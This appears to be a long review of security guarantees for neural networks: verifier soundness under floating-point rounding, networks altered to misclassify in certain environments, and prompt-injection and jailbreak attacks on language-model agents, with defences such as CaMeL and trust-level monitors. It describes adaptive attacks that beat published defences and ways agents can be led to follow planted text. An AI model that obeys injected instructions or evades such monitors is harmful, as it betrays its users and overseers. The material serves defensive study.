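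| Attacker's limit | Image received | Label | Radius | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) | Cat | 0.23 | Accept |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Cat | 0.13 | Accept |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.3, 0) | Cat | 0.03 | Reject |
| 0.3 | (0.1, 0.4, 0) | Dog | 0.06 | Reject |

With a limit of 0.3, the attacker obtains a certificate for "dog", but its radius is much smaller than the attack. After any successful attack, a valid certificate cannot reach the original image, because that image has a different label. Since the original image lies within the attacker's limit, the certificate's radius must be smaller than that limit. An operator who knows the limit can therefore trust that any label the system accepts is the one the network would have given the original image, though that label may still be an ordinary mistake.

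The system also rejects some correct labels. At a limit of 0.2, the original image has a large enough radius, but an attacker can shrink it to 0.03 without changing the label, and the system then rejects the image. The system is certain to accept the image after an attack only if the original's radius is more than twice the limit. Cullen and colleagues describe a type of network with this kind of rejection built in. It gives any two inputs within ε of each other the same label, unless it declines to answer for at least one of them.

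All this depends on knowing the attacker's limit. If the operator assumes a limit of 0.05 and the attacker uses 0.3, the system accepts the label "dog". Cullen and colleagues regard small certified radii as only a rough warning sign of an attack. That is fair when the limit is unknown, because many clean images have small radii too.

A certificate for a clean test image with a known label is much more informative than one for a received image, because it guarantees the correct answer under every allowed attack. A certificate for a received image shows at most that the attack did not change the network's answer, and only if the attacker stayed within the certified radius.

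### The charge of false confidence

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Operators who hear that a model has a guarantee may neglect other protections, even though the guarantee covers only the stated class of attacks. Koblitz and Menezes similarly criticize the phrase "provable security" in cryptography.

Certificates may help attackers. A certified radius marks a region with no adversarial examples, so an attacker can search outside it. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. But an attacker with white-box access can calculate the certificates, so secrecy helps only against attackers without that access.

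One objection is that a partial guarantee is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent. This prediction about users' behaviour does not affect the mathematics. It is a good reason to publish the threat model, the size of the allowed changes and the test data alongside any certified figure, but a weaker reason to stop using certificates.

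### Proofs use real numbers, computers round

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Deployed networks almost always use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round the rest. The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, and therefore

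2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of the additions can change the answer. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the system processes together. On some systems it varies from run to run.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Careful verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

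This precaution does not ensure practical soundness. Suppose a verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Both steps are exact, so its interval contains only 1. A deployed network that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ outputs 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used the network's order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and contained the output.

Szász and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If a system may add numbers in any order, some input and order of calculation will always produce an output outside the interval that a verifier computes using interval bounds. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not solve the problem. Verifiers that use straight-line bounds have the same problem because they also add numbers in some order. Checking every order would be safe but quickly becomes impossible, and Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order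 with the lowest result is NP-hard.

### Networks that behave differently in use

Szász and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by altering an MNIST network in several ways so that it classified digits normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One version was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another was sensitive to the order of additions. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

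Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in more than one configuration, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images, since each version of the network could misclassify them in some environment.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision of the numbers | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
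| Order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers included β-CROWN, a core part of the program that won VNN-COMP 2026. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck, because nothing in those verifiers' methods guarantees a pass.

The results for the hardest version are less worrying than they look, because that network classified normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. The verifiers missed a failure that is possible under the arithmetic but that nobody observed. The harder version and the version sensitive to precision each failed in a real environment. But all these networks were built to deceive, so the experiment mainly concerns operators who obtain a network from someone they do not trust.

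### Rounding in ordinary networks

Murray tested whether rounding also invalidates certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. The experiment used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates an upper limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the image changes. The certifier uses exact fractions, and a computer has checked the proof that it is correct. It overestimates how much the scores can change, which might leave enough margin for rounding errors.

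That room was not always enough. For each of three image networks, Murray collected 30 cases in which the 32-bit network gave different labels to a certified image and a neighbour within the certified distance. But these distances were very small, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray also searched around every certified test image at the limits normally used for these networks, such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 on MNIST, and found no false certificate.

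Murray then altered the weights so that very large numbers cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. This time the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On altered networks for other datasets, it refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

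For an honestly trained network with 32-bit numbers, rounding is therefore a minor risk compared with the choice of threat model. But the certifier cannot confirm this for a given network, because it does not measure the rounding errors. It gave nearly the same results for the ordinary and altered networks.

### Making the proof match the computation

One remedy is to subtract an allowance for rounding from the margin by which the correct score leads. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores for any image within the allowed distance, and certifies the original image only if the remaining margin is large enough. This method rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. A developer can reduce the allowance by running the network once more with 64-bit numbers and measuring some of the quantities in the calculation.

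| Data set | Certified, ignoring rounding | With the allowance | With the allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

In networks that use 32-bit numbers, the allowance only slightly reduces the number of images certified, except on CIFAR-10, and each check takes only milliseconds. With 64-bit numbers the allowance does not reduce the number of images certified, while with 16-bit numbers the method certifies none.

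Allowing for rounding can reduce the number of certified images much more in other verifiers. Murray ran GPUPoly, which tracks possible values through every layer, on the same CIFAR-10 network with a smaller set of allowed changes. GPUPoly certified 41.26% of the images with a correct label when it ignored 32-bit rounding, but only 0.02% when it used its own 32-bit analysis.

Another remedy is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Additions are then exact unless a number becomes too large to store, so their order no longer matters. Multiplications still round, but by a known maximum amount. Szász and colleagues mention this as a promising route to practically sound verification. The developer would have to convert the network and then verify the converted version.

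An operator can also keep floating-point numbers but fix their precision, the rounding rule and the exact order of operations. Szász and colleagues expect interval methods to be practically sound if the verifier follows all these details. The resulting proof would apply only to that setup, so a new graphics processor or a software update could require another proof.

The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers that could do this. It gives the example of SoftSign, a function used inside some networks, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does with 32-bit numbers. A verifier can account for this only if it analyses the code rather than the textbook formula. So far, these tools do not scale well to large networks. According to Murray, they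 solve few of the cases in one benchmark for such tools, which includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are also programs, with rounding errors and bugs of their own. Szász and colleagues ran some of their verifiers on a network that Zombori and colleagues had designed to cause numerical errors in verifiers. Eight configurations produced a result, and three of them wrongly certified images. All three relied on optimisation software in addition to simple bounds.

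The VNN-COMP 2026 competition discourages wrong answers with a heavy penalty. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one and scores nothing for "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to check it. They therefore penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

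Rounding also complicates this check. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network is robust to every change up to 0.1 but fails at 0.10005. A verifier that proves robustness up to 0.1 is correct, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit the change of 0.10005 as a counterexample and also be marked correct.

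In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to stay strictly within the original limits, then ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly violated the property, the counterexample was valid, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but tools that had reported a proof lost none, since such a small difference could come from rounding. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so a borderline verdict could still depend on how it runs the network.

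The organisers counted these errors in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. These counts include real violations for which a tool failed to supply a valid counterexample, not just false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's one error was probably also an invalid counterexample, because the competition's results list that case as undecided.

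A low error count doesn't show that a tool is sound, either. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and can report that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 204 properties as if it had proved them, and made only two errors, so the scoring could not reliably distinguish proofs from correct guesses.

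Some benchmarks are designed to expose false proofs. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into neural networks. Another, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that attacks such as PGD have trouble finding. The verifier NeuralSAT had eight errors on SoundnessBench's 60 cases. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers for scoring, which would catch a false proof even if no competing tool found the counterexample.

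In the longer term, they want to require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. A checker can be much simpler than a verifier, and so easier to get right, but it would also have to account for rounding. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues had a computer-checked proof of correctness and still issued false certificates, because the proof assumed a network that calculates with real numbers.

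## Guarantees for language models and agents

Security guarantees for image classifiers against a class of adversaries do not carry over easily to jailbreaks of language models. Those guarantees cover attackers who must keep the altered image close to the original, but a jailbreak attacker writes the whole prompt, so there is no original to compare it with. People can also disagree about whether the model's answer is harmful.

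### Any text is allowed

The simplest perturbation set for text contains every string that fits in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. This set is precisely defined but too large to search exhaustively. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG, a well-known gradient attack, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to find a 20-token addition to a prompt. Those 256,000 queries cover a negligible fraction of the possible sequences.

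Perturbation sets for images are also huge, but projected gradient descent (PGD) can follow the gradient through them. Text is discrete, so the gradient gives only a rough hint about which word replacement might help. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. Evaluators therefore have no text attack as dependable as PGD, and a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

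A separate problem is that "harmful" has no universal definition for language models, as Vassilev (2025) points out in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Vassilev instead lets each organisation write a policy that forbids certain prompts. But the same prompt can be acceptable from one person and not from another. A question about how people break the encryption banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. The correct label depends on the person's intent, which the text may not reveal.

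Evaluators often use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and attacks can fool that model too. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

Actions are easier to define than harmful text. Whether an agent sent an email to a particular address is usually a matter of fact. A guarantee can therefore state exactly that an agent will not take a certain action, whatever text an attacker plants in a web page. AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, gives an agent tools such as email and a calendar, then automatically checks whether it carried out the attacker's task. The check sometimes fails, and Nasr and colleagues needed human judges for some disputed cases.

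### Certificates for a limited number of edits

Some text systems do have an original input. A spam filter, for example, might have to recognise a known message after someone has reworded it. Suppose the message has 50 words and the attacker may replace up to two of them, choosing from four synonyms for each. This gives 19,801 possible messages, including the original. A program can run the filter on all of them, and if the label never changes, the result is a certificate. With up to five replacements there are about 2.2 billion messages, so a practical certificate needs bounds or voting, as it does for images. The certificate also assumes that no permitted synonym changes the message's meaning.

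A guarantee can also assume that the attacker controls a limited number of documents but can write anything in them. Many systems retrieve passages for a language model to use in its answer. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes RobustRAG, which splits the passages into groups, processes each group in isolation, and combines the results so that a corrupted minority cannot control the answer. RobustRAG certifies a minimum answer quality for a limited number of corrupted passages.

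Suppose a system answers a question separately from each of ten passages and takes a majority vote. If seven of the answers are A and three are B, an attacker who rewrites one passage can change only one vote, so A still wins six to four. An attacker who rewrites two passages can force a tie. The certificate covers every wording of the one corrupted passage, but it fails if the attacker can publish enough pages to fill the search results.

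Neither kind of limit suits jailbreaks, where the attacker writes everything.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Many developers have no usable limit to place on the attacker, so they test their defences on a list of known attacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, lowered the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 of the prompts still worked, and the 4.4% figure does not cover prompts an attacker might write after studying the classifiers.

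In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested how much such figures are worth. They took 12 published defences and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to beat it. All the methods repeat the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the result and improving on the best attempts. They belong to four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's slopes to choose replacement tokens. Nasr and colleagues used one only against a defence called RPO.
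- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model on the scores of its own attempts.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The table gives the rates that Nasr and colleagues reached with automated attacks. For the filters, the target was an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

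| Type of defence | Name | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A test hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
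| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues tested it, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their own search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% was measured on a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time, enough to reveal a problem without the search attack.

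MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this failure to that of image classifiers trained on a fixed set of weak attacks. They think only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

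MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since these probably came from injected text. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows the design, the 95% figure would be the relevant one.

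More detailed results on AgentDojo show how much work the search attack needed and how much the defences reduced the agent's usefulness. The last column is the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
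| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

PIGuard made attacks harder but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have helped on GPT-5 Mini, although the search varies a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well.

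The search attack and the human competitors had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The competition results also show that an average success rate is a poor measure of security. In one scenario, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. If submissions were independent, an attacker with a 0.4% chance each time would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries.

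The best models have become harder to attack since then. In late 2026 results from the security company Gray Swan, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is a better test than a published list, but it doesn't cover an attacker who makes a hundred attempts against one target. On GPT-5 Mini in 2025, half of the search attack's successes took 58 queries or more.

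Nasr and colleagues show that a near-zero failure rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts, as earlier work had shown for image defences. Their results do not give the failure rate of all defences, because they chose defences of different types.

### Vassilev's impossibility proof

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in a May 2026 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that the problem is permanent. The article concludes that for any policy, some prompts will get past the guardrails that enforce it. The press reported this in broad terms, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

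The proof assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, so a guardrail is a program that checks statements. In the first version of the theorem, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

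1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
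3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one prompt. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops when the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
4. This program is short, because n appears in it only once. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
5. The program would then output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt.

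The theorem establishes that some true statements about forbidden prompts have no proof that the checker can accept, but those statements are about the length of computer programs. Vassilev uses only the word "Thus" to get from them to a claim about prompts that evade the policy, and that claim does not follow.

For example, suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the digit 7. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and for some of them the checker cannot prove how long a program must be to output them. A one-line filter still blocks them all, because blocking a prompt doesn't require the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The proof even assumes that a program can identify the forbidden prompts, since the search program in the third step has to list them.

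Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose context windows are finite. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not accept the statement, but rejecting a false statement is the correct result.

The claim that guardrails will always have gaps may still be true for a policy against harmful requests, which is very different from a policy against the digit 7. Vassilev's informal argument for the claim is stronger than the proof. It is that language is ambiguous, requests can be disguised in endless ways, and attackers keep finding new ones.

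*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) studies guardrails that decide whether an agent may run a program. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. For the sets of dangerous programs the paper considers, no guardrail can be both, because it would have to decide exactly which programs are dangerous, and the paper shows that no algorithm can do this. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

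This result still allows a useful guarantee. A guardrail that runs only programs from a short list that people have proved safe is sound, although it also blocks many harmless programs. Similarly, sound but incomplete verifiers for image classifiers fail to certify some inputs on which the classifier is robust.

### A breaking prompt may exist and still be hard to find

Even if every set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it, the attacker still has to find that prompt, just as someone attacking a cipher has to find the key. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing one.

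According to Help Net Security's summary, Vassilev therefore advises defenders to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In the announcement by NIST (2026), Vassilev describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

Nasr and colleagues' search attack needed few queries to break the 2025 defences on AgentDojo. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Updating the guardrails would make attacks harder to find only if the new rules also stopped variations on the known attacks.

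### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

A developer can instead assume that attackers will fool the model, and restrict what a fooled model can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, does this by separating the user's instructions from the data that the agent reads. In outline, it works like this:

1. The system turns the user's request into a plan before any untrusted text can influence it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python that specifies which tools to use.
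2. The system carries out the plan. Text from emails and web pages can supply values, such as the date of a meeting, but it cannot add new steps.
3. The system keeps track of where the data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the system checks the origin of the data and the context against a security policy, and blocks calls that the policy forbids.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the meeting notes on a web page and email a summary to a colleague at an address the user provides. An attacker has planted text in the notes.

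| The attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the user's private files to a stranger | Fails, because the plan contains no such step |
| Send the summary to a different address | Fails, because the address came from the user |
| Put a false date in the summary | Can succeed, because the summary uses the text of the notes |

The first two attacks fail whatever text the page contains, even if that text completely fools the model. This guarantee doesn't require a definition of harmful language because it concerns the agent's actions.

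The guarantee depends on the plan and the policy. If the user had asked the agent to email everyone named in the notes, the recipients would come from the untrusted page, and only a suitable policy could stop an attacker from adding an address. CaMeL also assumes an honest user, so it does not address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

An ordinary sandbox, which limits the tools an agent can use, gives less protection than CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's checks can tell two emails apart by where their contents came from.

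*Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies the use of Python as a weakness, because errors can change a program's course and make it hard to analyse in advance how information will flow. For instance, if a plan stops with an error only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who can see whether the next step ran learns something about the file. A check on the contents of outgoing messages would miss this leak because the plan never sent the file anywhere.

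The main drawback is that the agent can no longer do some tasks. If a user asks an agent to open an email and do whatever it requests, the system cannot write the full plan before reading the email. Nasr and colleagues say that designs of this type suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what the agent can accomplish. They left CaMeL out of their experiments because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They suggest that a useful test would focus on tasks where the agent's next step depends on the data.

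### Proved limits on authority, measured resistance in text

Shkolnikov's July 2026 design lets the model read untrusted text but gives that text no authority to cause actions. Every input has a trust level that depends on how it arrived. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and web results. A separate program called the monitor, which contains no language model, uses these levels to decide what the system may do.

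The monitor relies mainly on two rules. First, when the system combines inputs, the result gets the lowest trust level among them. Second, the monitor allows an action only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed minimum trust level. If a web page contains an instruction to send an email, that instruction has the lowest trust level, so the monitor blocks the action however persuasive the wording is.

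Because there are only a few trust levels, a program can check the rules exhaustively. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a low-trust input changed the system's task or authorised an action. Adding inputs to a combination can lower its trust level but never raise it, and Shkolnikov uses this to extend the proof to combinations of any depth.

The proof covers all possible text because the monitor looks only at the labels. It would hold even if the supplier had trained the model to help attackers. But it assumes that the system labels every input correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the software that carries out actions. If an operator labelled a web page as a system instruction, for example, the page's author would have full authority.

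The text of the model's answers has no such guarantee. To protect it, Shkolnikov uses the model to strip commands from untrusted inputs, then marks each input with its trust level. This raised the share of injections the system resisted from 27% to 94% on one model, Gemma 4 26B. On attack templates from AgentDojo, the share rose from 3% to 89%. The share of ordinary tasks the system did well fell from 77% to 73%.

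The remaining failures affected only the answer. In one case, the operator asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters, and an injected instruction made the model write a haiku. That was harmless, but a false statement in a summary might not be. If someone reads in the summary that an invoice is due and pays it, the attacker has caused an action without breaking any of the monitor's rules.

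Shkolnikov also tested attacks that adapt to the defence, with a different language model as the attacker. The system resisted 87% of them (95% confidence interval 70% to 95%), and none led to an unauthorised action. The 87% is probably optimistic, because the attacker had a budget of only 10 for each of 30 scenarios. If this budget counts attempts the way Nasr and colleagues do, their search would have missed at least half of its successes with a budget of 10. Shkolnikov calls a defence that its own developers could not break "only a floor" and invites others to attack the system.

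A larger attack budget could lower the 87%, but it could not change the limit on authority, which does not depend on how well the model resists injections. The two results should therefore be reported separately, and success in one is not evidence for the other.

Shkolnikov describes CaMeL's proof as applying to an agent's tool calls and the data that passes between them, whereas the proof for Shkolnikov's monitor applies to every channel the model reads and also fixes which task the system performs. Neither proof ensures that an answer is true.

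### Claims about the cost of an attack

Limits on actions do not help when the answer itself is dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon. For jailbreaks that seek such answers, a developer can try to show that a successful attack would take a lot of effort to find.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

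| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | With expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The first two costs are much more certain than the others. FAR.AI found working attacks on Grok 4.5 for about $58, so a capable attacker needs to spend no more than that. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reports that the building blocks of some successful attacks came from public sources that a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

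The $14,200 figure comes from a search that failed. With no successes in 1,000 random combinations, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 330 such combinations works on either of the two stronger models. This result doesn't cover techniques outside FAR.AI's collection. The figure is therefore a lower bound on cost only for attackers who search as FAR.AI did, and someone with a better idea might spend far less. FAR.AI says that meeting its accompanying safety standard does not make a model secure.

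Even if the true cost were $14,200, it would be tiny by the standards of cryptography. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not have security based on computational hardness if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The cost may still deter a casual attacker. But a universal jailbreak is reusable, so a group could share the expense, and an attacker who cannot afford to break one model can turn to a weaker one.

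The risk from a jailbreak depends on more than how hard it is to find. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a framework for rating jailbreaks that defeat a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

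| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
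| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. For example, a jailbreak that only helps someone overload a website gives them little new capability, because attackers can already buy that service.

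The scores can change even if the model does not, so each rating needs a date. A jailbreak that took a large budget to discover becomes easy to obtain once someone publishes it. The capability score can fall as other tools improve, because the framework compares a jailbreak with whatever attackers can already use. The early draft of its own severity scale that Anthropic had published in July also used a moving baseline, according to Tom's Hardware.

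The framework helps developers decide which known jailbreaks to fix first. It does not rate a model's robustness, because a low score for one jailbreak does not limit how severe an undiscovered one could be. The Forum is collecting comments on version 1.0 until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then.
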